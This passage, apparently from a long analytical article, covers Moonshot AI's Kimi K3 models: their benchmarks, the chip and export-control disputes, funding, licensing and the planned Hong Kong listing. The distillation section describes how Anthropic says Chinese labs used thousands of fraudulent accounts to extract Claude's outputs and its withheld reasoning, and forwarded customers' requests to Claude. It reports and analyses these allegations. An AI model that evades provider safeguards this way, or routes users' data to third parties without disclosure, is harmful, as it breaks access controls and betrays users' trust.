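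K3.1 Pro does best at command-line work. In October it scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the highest score of any model, while K3 had scored 13%. It is much weaker at scientific research with similar tools, where it scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Among open-weight models, it was far ahead in October. The next best, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, had 32 points, fewer than Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5.

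Moonshot has also made the model faster. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives a speed of 77 tokens a second, more than twice K3's. But American companies have cut their prices as well. K3 was cheaper than the models ranked above it, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol costs the same per token as K3.1 Pro and scores nine points higher on version 5.

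## The disputes over Claude outputs and Nvidia chips

Anthropic and the US government have accused Moonshot of training its models on answers from Claude, one of Kimi's main competitors. American officials also suspect the company of obtaining Nvidia chips it was not allowed to buy. Moonshot denies that training on Claude's answers explains K3's performance, and it has not disclosed which chips it used.

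### Anthropic's charges in February 2026

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It first publicly accused Moonshot on 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Anthropic wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get access anyway, and had made more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with Claude. It attributed over 3.4 million of them to Moonshot.

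By this account, Moonshot's requests focused on agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and image interpretation, and it later tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind Claude's answers. These skills fit what the company was building at the time, since K2.5, its first K2 model with vision, had come out a month earlier. But most agent developers want the same skills, and Anthropic did not say when the exchanges took place or which Kimi model they helped train.

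Anthropic said it had identified Moonshot by matching technical data attached to the requests with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. That would be strong evidence, but Anthropic did not publish the data. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* (2026) reported the next day that none of the three companies had officially replied.

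### Kimi customers who got answers from Claude

The September charges were more serious. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a 154-page report published on 10 September, named seven Chinese companies. The table gives Anthropic's figures from both reports for exchanges with Claude.

| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | — | Over 151 million, May to July |
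| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | — | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | — | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| SenseTime | — | No figure |

Anthropic said that Moonshot had forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and shown them Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. According to Anthropic, Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges and recovered Claude's full reasoning from them to use in training. Anthropic normally withholds that reasoning to make distillation harder.

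At the rate of those ten days, Moonshot would have forwarded about 2.8 million requests in three months, or roughly an eighth of the 23 million exchanges. Anthropic did not say how the rest divided between customers' requests and ones Moonshot wrote itself, or how many of the answers Moonshot used in training.

Some of the forwarded requests contained sensitive material. One user, whom Anthropic thought was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, gave Kimi surveillance records of one person in Chengdu from hundreds of cameras and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. An engineer working for a large state-owned company revealed internal code and valid passwords from several major Chinese firms. Anthropic did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers that a third party might receive their requests.

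If the charge is true, some judgments of Kimi's quality may also be unreliable, because people who used it through Moonshot between May and July may have been judging Claude's answers. Anthropic did not say that any testing firm's requests had been forwarded. Outsiders can rule out the problem by running the downloaded weights on their own machines, as Irregular did with K3.

### Washington's version and Moonshot's reply

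Between these two reports, the White House made a narrower accusation about K3. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable to develop K3, Egypt Independent reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then threatened sanctions, writing that "open source is not open season on American IP". He also raised the possibility of adding Chinese companies to the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* cites an administration official who said discussions about listing Moonshot were preliminary.

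Kratsios gave no evidence, and Anthropic's later report doesn't support his claim about which model was targeted. Anthropic wrote that the campaigns it had attributed to Chinese companies targeted its Opus models, and that Moonshot had sent the vast majority of the forwarded requests to Opus. Only one distillation case involved Fable or a model of the more powerful Mythos class. Zhipu was the only company Anthropic described as targeting Fable, and it gave up because of the model's safeguards. Kratsios may have had other information, such as evidence that Moonshot had bought Fable conversations from a reseller. But Anthropic published no proof that a competitor had distilled its best public model, though it had good reason to do so.

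Before Anthropic's September report, Huang Zhenxin, Moonshot's head of enterprise business, had denied distillation in an interview with Chinese state-run media. The company had also told National Business Daily that K3's improvements came from original changes to its architecture, according to CTech. By 22 September, Moonshot had still not commented publicly on the much more specific charge, unrelated to architecture, that it passed customers' requests to Claude.

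### Beijing's answer

The Chinese government's first direct response on K3 came on 27 July, the day Moonshot released the weights. In the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a spokesperson accused the United States of using "baseless excuses to smear Chinese enterprises". The ministry made four arguments:

- The United States had produced no actual evidence.
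- Its threats had no legal basis.
- Chinese models had appeared so soon after the American ones, and some were so good, that distillation could not explain them.
- American companies had distilled Chinese models for their own research, so Washington was applying a double standard.

The first argument fairly described what Washington had published about K3 by then. It is weaker against Anthropic's reports, which give dates, volumes and examples, though outsiders can't inspect the records behind them. The argument about timing is poor, because collecting a few million answers takes only weeks. The ministry named no American company that had distilled a Chinese model. Cursor did build a model on K2.5, but Moonshot had published those weights for others to use and described the arrangement as authorised.

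The double standard is more awkward for Anthropic itself, which agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Lichtenberg (2026) described the February accusations as part of a long debate about "where fraud ends and industry standard practice begins". Anthropic's history weakens the claim that only Chinese companies have taken other people's work to train models, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's accusations are false.

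American law enforcement and intelligence agencies joined the accusation on 8 September. They said that six Chinese companies had extracted outputs on a large scale from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, possibly with the Chinese government's knowledge. The next day Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, asked Washington to stop making false accusations and attributed China's progress to scientific self-reliance and open cooperation, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Analysts told CTV News that the threat of sanctions could wreck attempts at dialogue between the two governments on AI safety.

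### The Chinese regulator's investigation

While another part of the Chinese government was dismissing the accusations, the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, began to investigate them. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported in September that officials had gone to both companies' offices and questioned executives and employees to find out how much data had leaked.

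The regulator was investigating whether Chinese military, police and company data had reached an American firm in breach of China's data security rules, not whether Moonshot had wronged Anthropic. Stan (2026) reports in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that the regulator summoned all seven companies but soon focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in Anthropic's report. Alibaba's campaign was more than six times as large as Moonshot's, but Anthropic did not accuse Alibaba of forwarding its own customers' requests.

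The investigation gives Anthropic's account some support, since Chinese officials don't want to help an American company and are unlikely to have sent staff to Moonshot's offices over a story they thought absurd. It doesn't confirm the account, because a regulator may investigate a possible leak of military data even if it doubts the source. The Cyberspace Administration can order a company to withdraw a product without going to court. It had not decided on any penalty by 22 September, and no outcome seems to have become public since.

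### What Claude's answers could have contributed

If Moonshot did collect 23 million exchanges and trained on all of them, and each answer contained 2,000 tokens, the answers would total 46 billion tokens, equal to about 0.3% of the text used to pretrain K2. That is far too little to teach a model most of what it knows, but it is a lot of material for the later stages of training, when a developer teaches a pretrained model how to reason and act.

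DeepSeek showed in its R1 paper that a smaller collection can substantially improve a model. It fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's reasoning, and the model scored 72.6 on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. The same Qwen model scored 47.0 after extensive reinforcement learning without R1's examples. DeepSeek owned both R1 and the examples, so nobody objected. Anthropic said its own research had also found large gains in coding, reasoning and agent work from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected.

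Claude's reasoning would therefore have been useful to Moonshot. It could have supplied a style of writing, as well as examples of an agent planning a job, choosing a tool or recovering from an error. Moonshot had worked hard to create such examples for K2 with simulated tools and users. Requests from real customers would have been valuable too, because people ask for things that developers don't think of.

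Moonshot could not have obtained Kimi Delta Attention, the MuonClip optimizer or Mooncake, the system that serves Kimi to its users, through distillation, because Claude's answers don't reveal how Anthropic built Claude. Moonshot also published these designs in enough detail for others to test and copy them. The 2.5-fold gain in training efficiency that Moonshot reports for K3 is mostly separate from distillation too, since it is based on how well the model predicts ordinary text. Neaher, an analyst interviewed by DW, said K3's success owed a great deal to talent, infrastructure and resources.

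Moonshot's reply about architecture is correct, but it doesn't address the part of training that Anthropic's accusation is about. That part is important, as K3.1 Pro scored 11 points higher than K3 on Artificial Analysis' index mostly because of further reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning doesn't require another company's answers, but it goes faster if the model has already learned from good examples.

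K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on several of Moonshot's tests, including long programming jobs and web research, which a model trained only to reproduce Opus's answers would be unlikely to do. Moonshot might have used Claude's answers to reach a good starting point more quickly and then improved the model further with its own training. In that case, both the accusation and much of Moonshot's defence would be true.

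### The difficulty of measuring it

No outside researcher appears to have published a measurement of how much of K2 or K3 derives from Claude. Two common ways to look for signs of distillation are to check whether a model sometimes identifies itself as another company's model and to compare the wording and structure of its answers with those of the suspected teacher.

Neither would settle the matter for Kimi. The web now contains so much text by Claude and ChatGPT that a model can pick up their habits in ordinary pretraining. K3 could also mistake itself for Claude because Moonshot trained it partly in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, whose standard instructions state that the model is Claude Code.

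The cause of K3's uneven results is also unclear. The Decoder suggested that K3 was weak at hacking because filters had kept hacking material out of Claude's answers. Anthropic has since reported that a model distilled from a leading one can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. If that applied to K3, the filters would be a weaker explanation for its poor hacking results.

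A proper test of Claude's effect on K3 would require training one version with Claude's answers and one without, which only Moonshot could do. Anthropic has records of the answers it sent but cannot see what Moonshot did with them. In a February post, it wrote that the rapid progress of laboratories such as Moonshot depended "in significant part" on American models, but it gave no measurement of how much. Anthropic also competes with Moonshot and campaigns for stricter controls on chip exports to China. In the same post, it argued that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips and so strengthens the case for those controls.

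### Conflicting accounts of K3's chips

In late July Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had trained K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips supplied by Alibaba's cloud business. According to The Next Web, several people told Bloomberg that these were H200s, the most powerful processors in Nvidia's Hopper generation. Alibaba, one of Moonshot's largest investors, told Reuters that the claim about H200s was "completely groundless". It did not deny supplying Nvidia chips but declined to say which kind. Reuters could not confirm Bloomberg's story.

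Alibaba could be telling the truth about the H200s even if the rest of the story is right. The Hopper generation also includes the H800, which Moonshot used to train K2, and the H20, a much slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. Moonshot has mentioned its own H20s in connection with K3, but only for testing and measuring its software's speed.

Any of these chips could have trained K3. K3 needs about $6\times10^{23}$ operations for each trillion tokens of pretraining. An H200 or H800 can in theory perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second, so 20,000 of them running at 40% of that speed would process a little over a trillion tokens a day. If K3 was trained on as much text as K2, pretraining would have taken about two weeks. With H20s, which are about 15% as fast, it would have taken about three months. Reinforcement learning and failed experiments would add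 to both figures.

Kratsios separately accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, the American government says Moonshot both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds. The United States bars the sale of Blackwell chips to Chinese companies, and China restricts their import to protect its own chipmakers, so Moonshot could be in trouble with both governments.

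A person familiar with Moonshot told Bloomberg that the company had access to Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia, but did not say whether it rented or owned them. The Next Web names Thailand as the location. Moonshot was also looking for more Blackwells to train its next model.

Asia Tech Review's *Alibaba, Moonshot and the US government squabble over what trained Kimi K3* presents these accounts as rival descriptions of the same chips, but they are easier to reconcile if Moonshot used two sets. It could have pretrained K3 on Alibaba's Hoppers and used the Blackwells for experiments or reinforcement learning. The estimate above shows that Moonshot didn't need Blackwells for the main run, so a US finding that it had some would not by itself prove that K3 depended on them.

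Moonshot also has ties to Huawei, which makes the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI chips. Yang worked with Huawei on the PanGu model before he founded Moonshot, and Huawei's data storage business was among the partners when Moonshot released Mooncake as open-source software in November 2024. The Mooncake work concerned storing and moving data, so it provides little evidence of whether Moonshot could train a model of K3's size on Huawei's processors. Moonshot would have to rewrite much of its fastest software to do so, because it developed that software for Nvidia's chips.

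### When renting was legal and buying was not

Whether Moonshot broke American law depends more on who owned the chips and where they were than on which chips it used. Since 15 January 2026 the US government has considered applications to export H200s to China case by case instead of refusing them by default. The law firm Baker McKenzie says the conditions include independent testing in the United States, proof that American customers have enough chips, and checks on who might use the chips remotely. If the H200s were in China, their legality would therefore depend on whether someone had obtained an export licence.

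A Chinese company could not avoid the rules by buying chips for a data centre abroad. In guidance dated 31 May, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) told exporters to keep applying for licences when the recipient had its headquarters or parent company in China, wherever the chips were going. But a Chinese customer could generally rent chips in a data centre owned by a Thai or Malaysian company, and use them over the internet, without breaking American law.

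Moonshot's Blackwells could therefore have been entirely legal or a clear violation, and Bloomberg's source didn't give the detail needed to tell which. In July, BIS was investigating whether Chinese firms, including Moonshot, had gained illegal access to American chips.

### The rule of 19 November

The US government has since restricted renting as well. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips.

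Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also requires licences for sending such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because companies there might divert them. Exporters can still supply qualifying US-headquartered companies in those countries without a licence if they report the sales. A data centre owner in Thailand may now struggle to get new Blackwells, and would need a licence to use them for a large Chinese customer. The word "significant" presumably excludes small customers, but a company training a model with trillions of parameters is a large one.

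The Business Times, a Singapore newspaper, reported in November that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas chips. The forecast came from unnamed sources, and Moonshot has an interest in how people see the rule. It might play down the effect to discourage such controls, or exaggerate it to get sympathy or help from Beijing.

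The forecast implies a current gap of about six months, which fits the intervals from K2 to K2.5 and from K2.5 to K3, though K2 and K3 came out a year apart. In the simplest case, a company that loses half its computing power needs twice as long to train the same model, so the forecast would make sense if about half the computing power Moonshot uses for research and training were abroad.

How much computing power Moonshot loses under the November rule on remote access therefore depends heavily on where Alibaba's 20,000 chips are. The Next Web reports that these chips make up a substantial part of Moonshot's capacity but that their location is unclear, and that Chinese cloud companies have sometimes rented restricted chips overseas and leased them to customers in China. If Alibaba's chips are in China, the rule doesn't apply to them, and Moonshot loses mainly its Blackwells. If they are abroad,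 Moonshot could lose most of the computing power that trained K3 just as it prepares a larger successor.

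## Funding, ownership, the K3 licence and the planned Hong Kong listing

Moonshot had about 40 employees when it raised its first $60 million in 2023, at a valuation of about $300 million. By the autumn of 2026, its reported valuation was $50 billion.

### How the valuation rose

A valuation can include or exclude the new money a company is raising, and newspapers often don't say which. If investors value a company at $18 billion and put in $2 billion, the pre-money valuation is $18 billion, the post-money valuation is $20 billion, and the new investors own a tenth of the company.

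| Date | New money | Valuation | Basis of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $60 million | $300 million | Press reports |
| February 2024 | $1 billion, led by Alibaba | $2.5 billion | Press reports |
| August 2024 | $300 million, from Tencent and others | $3.3 billion | Press reports |
| Late 2025 | $500 million to $600 million | $3.8 billion pre-money | Valuation reported before the round closed |
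| March 2026 | Up to $1 billion sought | About $18 billion | Unnamed sources |
| May 2026 | About $2 billion | $20 billion post-money | Press reports |
| July 2026 | — | $31.5 billion or $35 billion | Conflicting press reports |
| August to October 2026 | — | $50 billion pre-money | Unnamed sources |

The March and May entries probably describe the same funding round. BroadChain's *Kimi母公司月之暗面(Moonshot AI)考虑香港IPO,已接洽中金、高盛* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg story, gives the March valuation of $18 billion. The Next Web's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing* gives a valuation of $20 billion after a $2 billion investment, or $18 billion before it. Moonshot seems to have kept the same pre-investment valuation and doubled the amount it raised.

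The two July figures could also be pre-money and post-money valuations of one round, but only if Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in it. China Money Network's *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) put the total Moonshot had raised at just over $5.5 billion in September. The company had already raised about $5.3 billion by May, so either the September total leaves out the July round or that round was small.

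Most of the rise in Moonshot's valuation came before K3. Reuters put the valuation at $30 billion in June, about eight times the late-2025 figure, and it then rose by about two thirds from June to October. Investors had reasons other than K3 to pay more in early 2026. K2.5 and K2.6 had gained users among Silicon Valley developers, as Gordon notes, and the January listings of Zhipu and MiniMax had established market prices for similar companies.

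Moonshot is still worth less than two of its Chinese rivals. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) reports valuations of about $74 billion for DeepSeek and $66 billion for Z.ai (Zhipu). DeepSeek was also raising 80 to 100 billion yuan (about $12 to $15 billion) in October, according to Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026). That is at least twice the $5.5 billion.

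### Who owns Moonshot

Yang is the largest shareholder of Moonshot's domestic entity, with about 51.8%, according to corporate filings cited by Caixin Global. Alibaba invested about $800 million in the company in early 2024, and reports at the time put its stake at about 36%. If both percentages applied to the same company, about 12% would be left for Tencent, other investors, the other founders and staff.

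The ownership figures probably apply to different companies. China restricts foreign ownership in parts of its internet industry, and many start-ups have got round this with a variable interest entity, or VIE. Investors buy shares in an overseas holding company, often in the Cayman Islands. Its Chinese subsidiary signs contracts with a separate domestic company that holds the necessary licences. Chinese citizens, usually the founders, own the domestic company on paper, but the contracts pass its profits and control to the holding company. Yang could therefore own most of the Beijing entity while Alibaba owned much more of the overseas company than the Beijing entity's register would suggest.

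Figures from the Recurrent AI dispute also make it unlikely that Yang truly owns 51.8% of Moonshot. Recurrent received 9.5% of the original shares, and one of its investors says Zhang Yutong received 14%. That would leave 76.5% for Yang and everyone else. Once Alibaba owned 36% of the company, those shares would have amounted to at most 49%, and later funding rounds would have reduced that further. Yang could own more only if he bought or received additional shares.

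Moonshot has since been dismantling this structure. It told shareholders in May 2026 that it would do so to meet Chinese requirements for overseas listings, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). It had first sought a waiver, The Next Web reports. In such a reorganisation, investors usually exchange their overseas shares for shares in the domestic company. The domestic entity became a joint stock company on 29 July, but KrASIA, in *Moonshot AI targets August 27 closing for pre-IPO round*, could not confirm from public records that every change was complete. If the investors' new shares were not yet on the register, Yang's 51.8% would be much larger than his share of the whole business.

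The 36% figure for Alibaba's stake is also out of date. The May 2026 round alone would have diluted the stake to about 32% if Alibaba had bought no more shares, but The Next Web lists Alibaba among the recent investors.

Yang and a co-founder reportedly sold some of their own shares in an early round. Moonshot denied this, and neither side has published documents that would settle the question. Money from such sales goes to the founders rather than the company. The sales are legal and fairly common, though they can make investors doubt the founders' confidence. Moonshot's prospectus for the planned Hong Kong listing may include a history of its shareholdings, as Hong Kong prospectuses normally do.

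### Revenue

According to one investor, Moonshot earned only $2.4 million in 2024. The figures for 2026 are much higher, but they are annualised, which typically means that the company multiplies one month's income from subscriptions and other regular business by 12. Income of $25 million in June therefore becomes annualised revenue of $300 million, even if the company earned much less in earlier months.

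The $300 million figure is for June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026), which cites unnamed people and gives $200 million for April. Some accounts date the $300 million to April, but they are probably wrong, because The Next Web also gave about $200 million for April in an article written in May.

Revenue rose again after K3. Zhang Yutong said on 18 July that annualised revenue from businesses had grown severalfold, but KrASIA points out that she gave no amount or period. Epoch AI's September estimate of about $1 billion a year would mean roughly $83 million a month, five times as much as in April.

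On these figures, Moonshot's revenue grew faster than its valuation, which fell from about 100 times annualised revenue in May and June to about 50 times in the autumn, even though the valuation itself rose. Investors were relying on customers to stay, although developers who pay by the token can switch models at any time. These reports don't include Moonshot's costs, so they don't show whether it makes a profit.

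KrASIA treats the demand for K3 as evidence of pricing power, because subscriptions sold out within 48 hours even though K3's output tokens cost nearly four times as much as K2.6's. But a service can also sell out because it has little capacity. Taboga's Bank of Italy paper emphasises Moonshot's shortage of capacity, which forced the company to turn away paying customers just as interest in the model was highest.

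### What K3's licence allows

K3's weights are free to download, but large companies that sell access to the model need Moonshot AI's permission. This business, called "Model as a Service" in the K3 licence, means letting customers run or fine-tune a model with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. A company in this business must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates together have revenue of more than $20 million in any 12 consecutive months.

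The licence doesn't specify a price for that agreement. Press reports put Moonshot's share of revenue at up to 30%. The examples below apply the rules to imaginary companies, assuming Moonshot takes the full 30% of a host's revenue from K3.

| Company | What it does with K3 | What it owes Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| Small host, $15 million a year in total | Sells $15 million of access to K3 | No separate agreement or payment |
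| Larger host, $50 million a year in total | Sells $6 million of access to K3 | An agreement, and $1.8 million |
| Bank, $10 billion a year | Uses K3 only for its own staff | Nothing |
| Maker of a coding app that earns $25 million a month | Runs K3 inside the app | The name "Kimi K3" on display |

The small host sells more access to K3 than the larger one but pays nothing, because the limit applies to a company's total revenue. Amazon would therefore need an agreement before selling any access to K3, however little it expected to earn. The app maker doesn't need an agreement because its customers get a finished product instead of direct access to the model. The app maker also wouldn't have to display the name if it used K3 through Moonshot or a hosting company that Moonshot had certified.

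At K3's launch price of $15 per million output tokens, a 30% share would give Moonshot $4.50 and leave the host $10.50 for chips, electricity, staff and profit. Hosts that pay this share have less room to undercut Moonshot. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) reports that seven companies offered K3 on OpenRouter the day the weights came out, most of them at Moonshot's own price. By September, Moonshot was discussing revenue-sharing agreements with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to China Money Network.

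K2's licence was much looser, requiring only that very large products display the model's name. K3's licence keeps that rule and adds the one for hosts. The display rule's revenue limit is $20 million a month, twelve times the hosts' limit of $20 million a year.

### Whether K3 is open

Interconnected, a technology blog, called the $20 million limit "comically low" and argued that almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Some Hugging Face users objected to the term "open weight" as well as "open source". One wrote that K3 was essentially a "licensable model", because larger companies have to ask before serving it.

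K3 is not open source in the usual sense. The Open Source Definition, the standard that most programmers use, requires a licence to permit any kind of use by anyone without a fee, and K3's does not. Willison credits Moonshot with consistently using "open weight" in its own materials, although others, including the Beijing city government, have called the model open source.

"Open weight" is a fairer description. A university can study K3, and a large bank can adapt it for internal use, without Moonshot's permission. But people also value open weights because companies can compete to run the same model more cheaply, and K3's licence restricts that competition more than K2's did.

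### The share prices of July 2026

K3's launch on 16 July coincided with a sharp fall in technology shares. Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that many investors treat as a way to bet on OpenAI, fell 9% on 17 July, in addition to the losses at TSMC and Z.ai. By early afternoon in New York, the Nasdaq 100 index was down 1.0%, Nvidia 1.2% and Meta more than 2.4%. Gordon reported that Apple briefly overtook Nvidia as the world's most valuable company.

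In October, Taboga compared this episode with the market's reaction to DeepSeek R1. For each release, Taboga chose the days when prices seemed to react and calculated the change from the first day's closing price to the last day's. For R1, this period begins four days after the model's release, because investors were slow to respond.

| Share or index | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
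|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| World technology shares | −4.2% | −4.4% |
| World semiconductor shares | −12.0% | −6.7% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | Not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Z.ai | Not yet listed | −35.1% |

The overall falls were almost the same size, but they affected different companies. R1 was reportedly cheap to train and use, so investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips. K3 was priced much closer to the leading American models and came with no similar claim about training costs. Taboga argues that investors saw K3 mainly as another very good model on the market, which was worst for companies selling similar models. Alibaba and Tencent also develop models, but they have cloud services, apps and many existing customers.

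Taboga doesn't claim that either model caused these changes. Both periods fell in an earnings season. In July 2026, investors were also already selling chip shares, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. The choice of dates is partly arbitrary, and the returns are not adjusted for market-wide movements. Alibaba and Tencent also own part of Moonshot, so K3's success may have helped their shares slightly.

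The contrast is sharper after a rough adjustment for movements in world technology shares. Nvidia did about 13 percentage points worse than those shares after R1 but almost exactly matched them after K3. Z.ai did 31 points worse in July, far too much to attribute to a bad week for technology. But the comparison can't show how shares in Chinese start-ups would have reacted to R1, because Z.ai and MiniMax were not yet listed.

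Demand for chips grew after R1's release, despite fears that the model would reduce it. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same period a year later. On OpenRouter, closed models from the four leading American developers fell from 64% of traffic in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026, but their traffic grew almost fortyfold. OpenRouter's customers can change models easily, so these figures probably overstate how much market share those developers lost elsewhere.

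### Where the Hong Kong listing stands

Moonshot was still a private company in early December 2026. According to reports from October, it was expected to list in Hong Kong in early 2027, and no later report seems to give a different date. The Thai news site PostToday (2026) reported on 19 October that the company had closed its latest funding round.

Moonshot began preparing for a Hong Kong listing before K3. China Daily's *Moonshot is said to consider Hong Kong IPO as AI stocks flourish* (2026) reported early talks with Goldman Sachs and China International Capital Corporation in March. In July Moonshot asked its shareholders to approve a listing. Early in September Chinese media reported that it had filed confidentially, which would keep its accounts private for the time being. TechNode noted that Moonshot had called an August rumour about the filing untrue, but this time said only that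 it had no comment and nothing to disclose.

In September, Moonshot reportedly wanted to raise about $3 billion. In October, *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026) put the figure at up to $5 billion, almost as much as the company had raised since its founding by the September count. If investors paid $5 billion for new shares at a pre-money valuation of $50 billion, they would own about 9% of Moonshot. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the company was also considering a second listing in Shanghai, partly because it needed cash and partly because so many companies were waiting to list in Hong Kong.

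Kitson warns that the Chinese data-security investigation could change the listing's date and valuation. Buyers will also have to price in the risks from the Recurrent investors' claim and the new American limits on renting chips.

Moonshot also has reasons to list soon. Zhipu's early investors can sell their shares from January 2027, when a one-year restriction ends, and heavy selling could lower the price investors will pay for similar companies. Some of the institutions in Moonshot's latest round told the Chinese publication behind KrASIA's report that the first quarter of 2027 still looked like a relatively good time to list.
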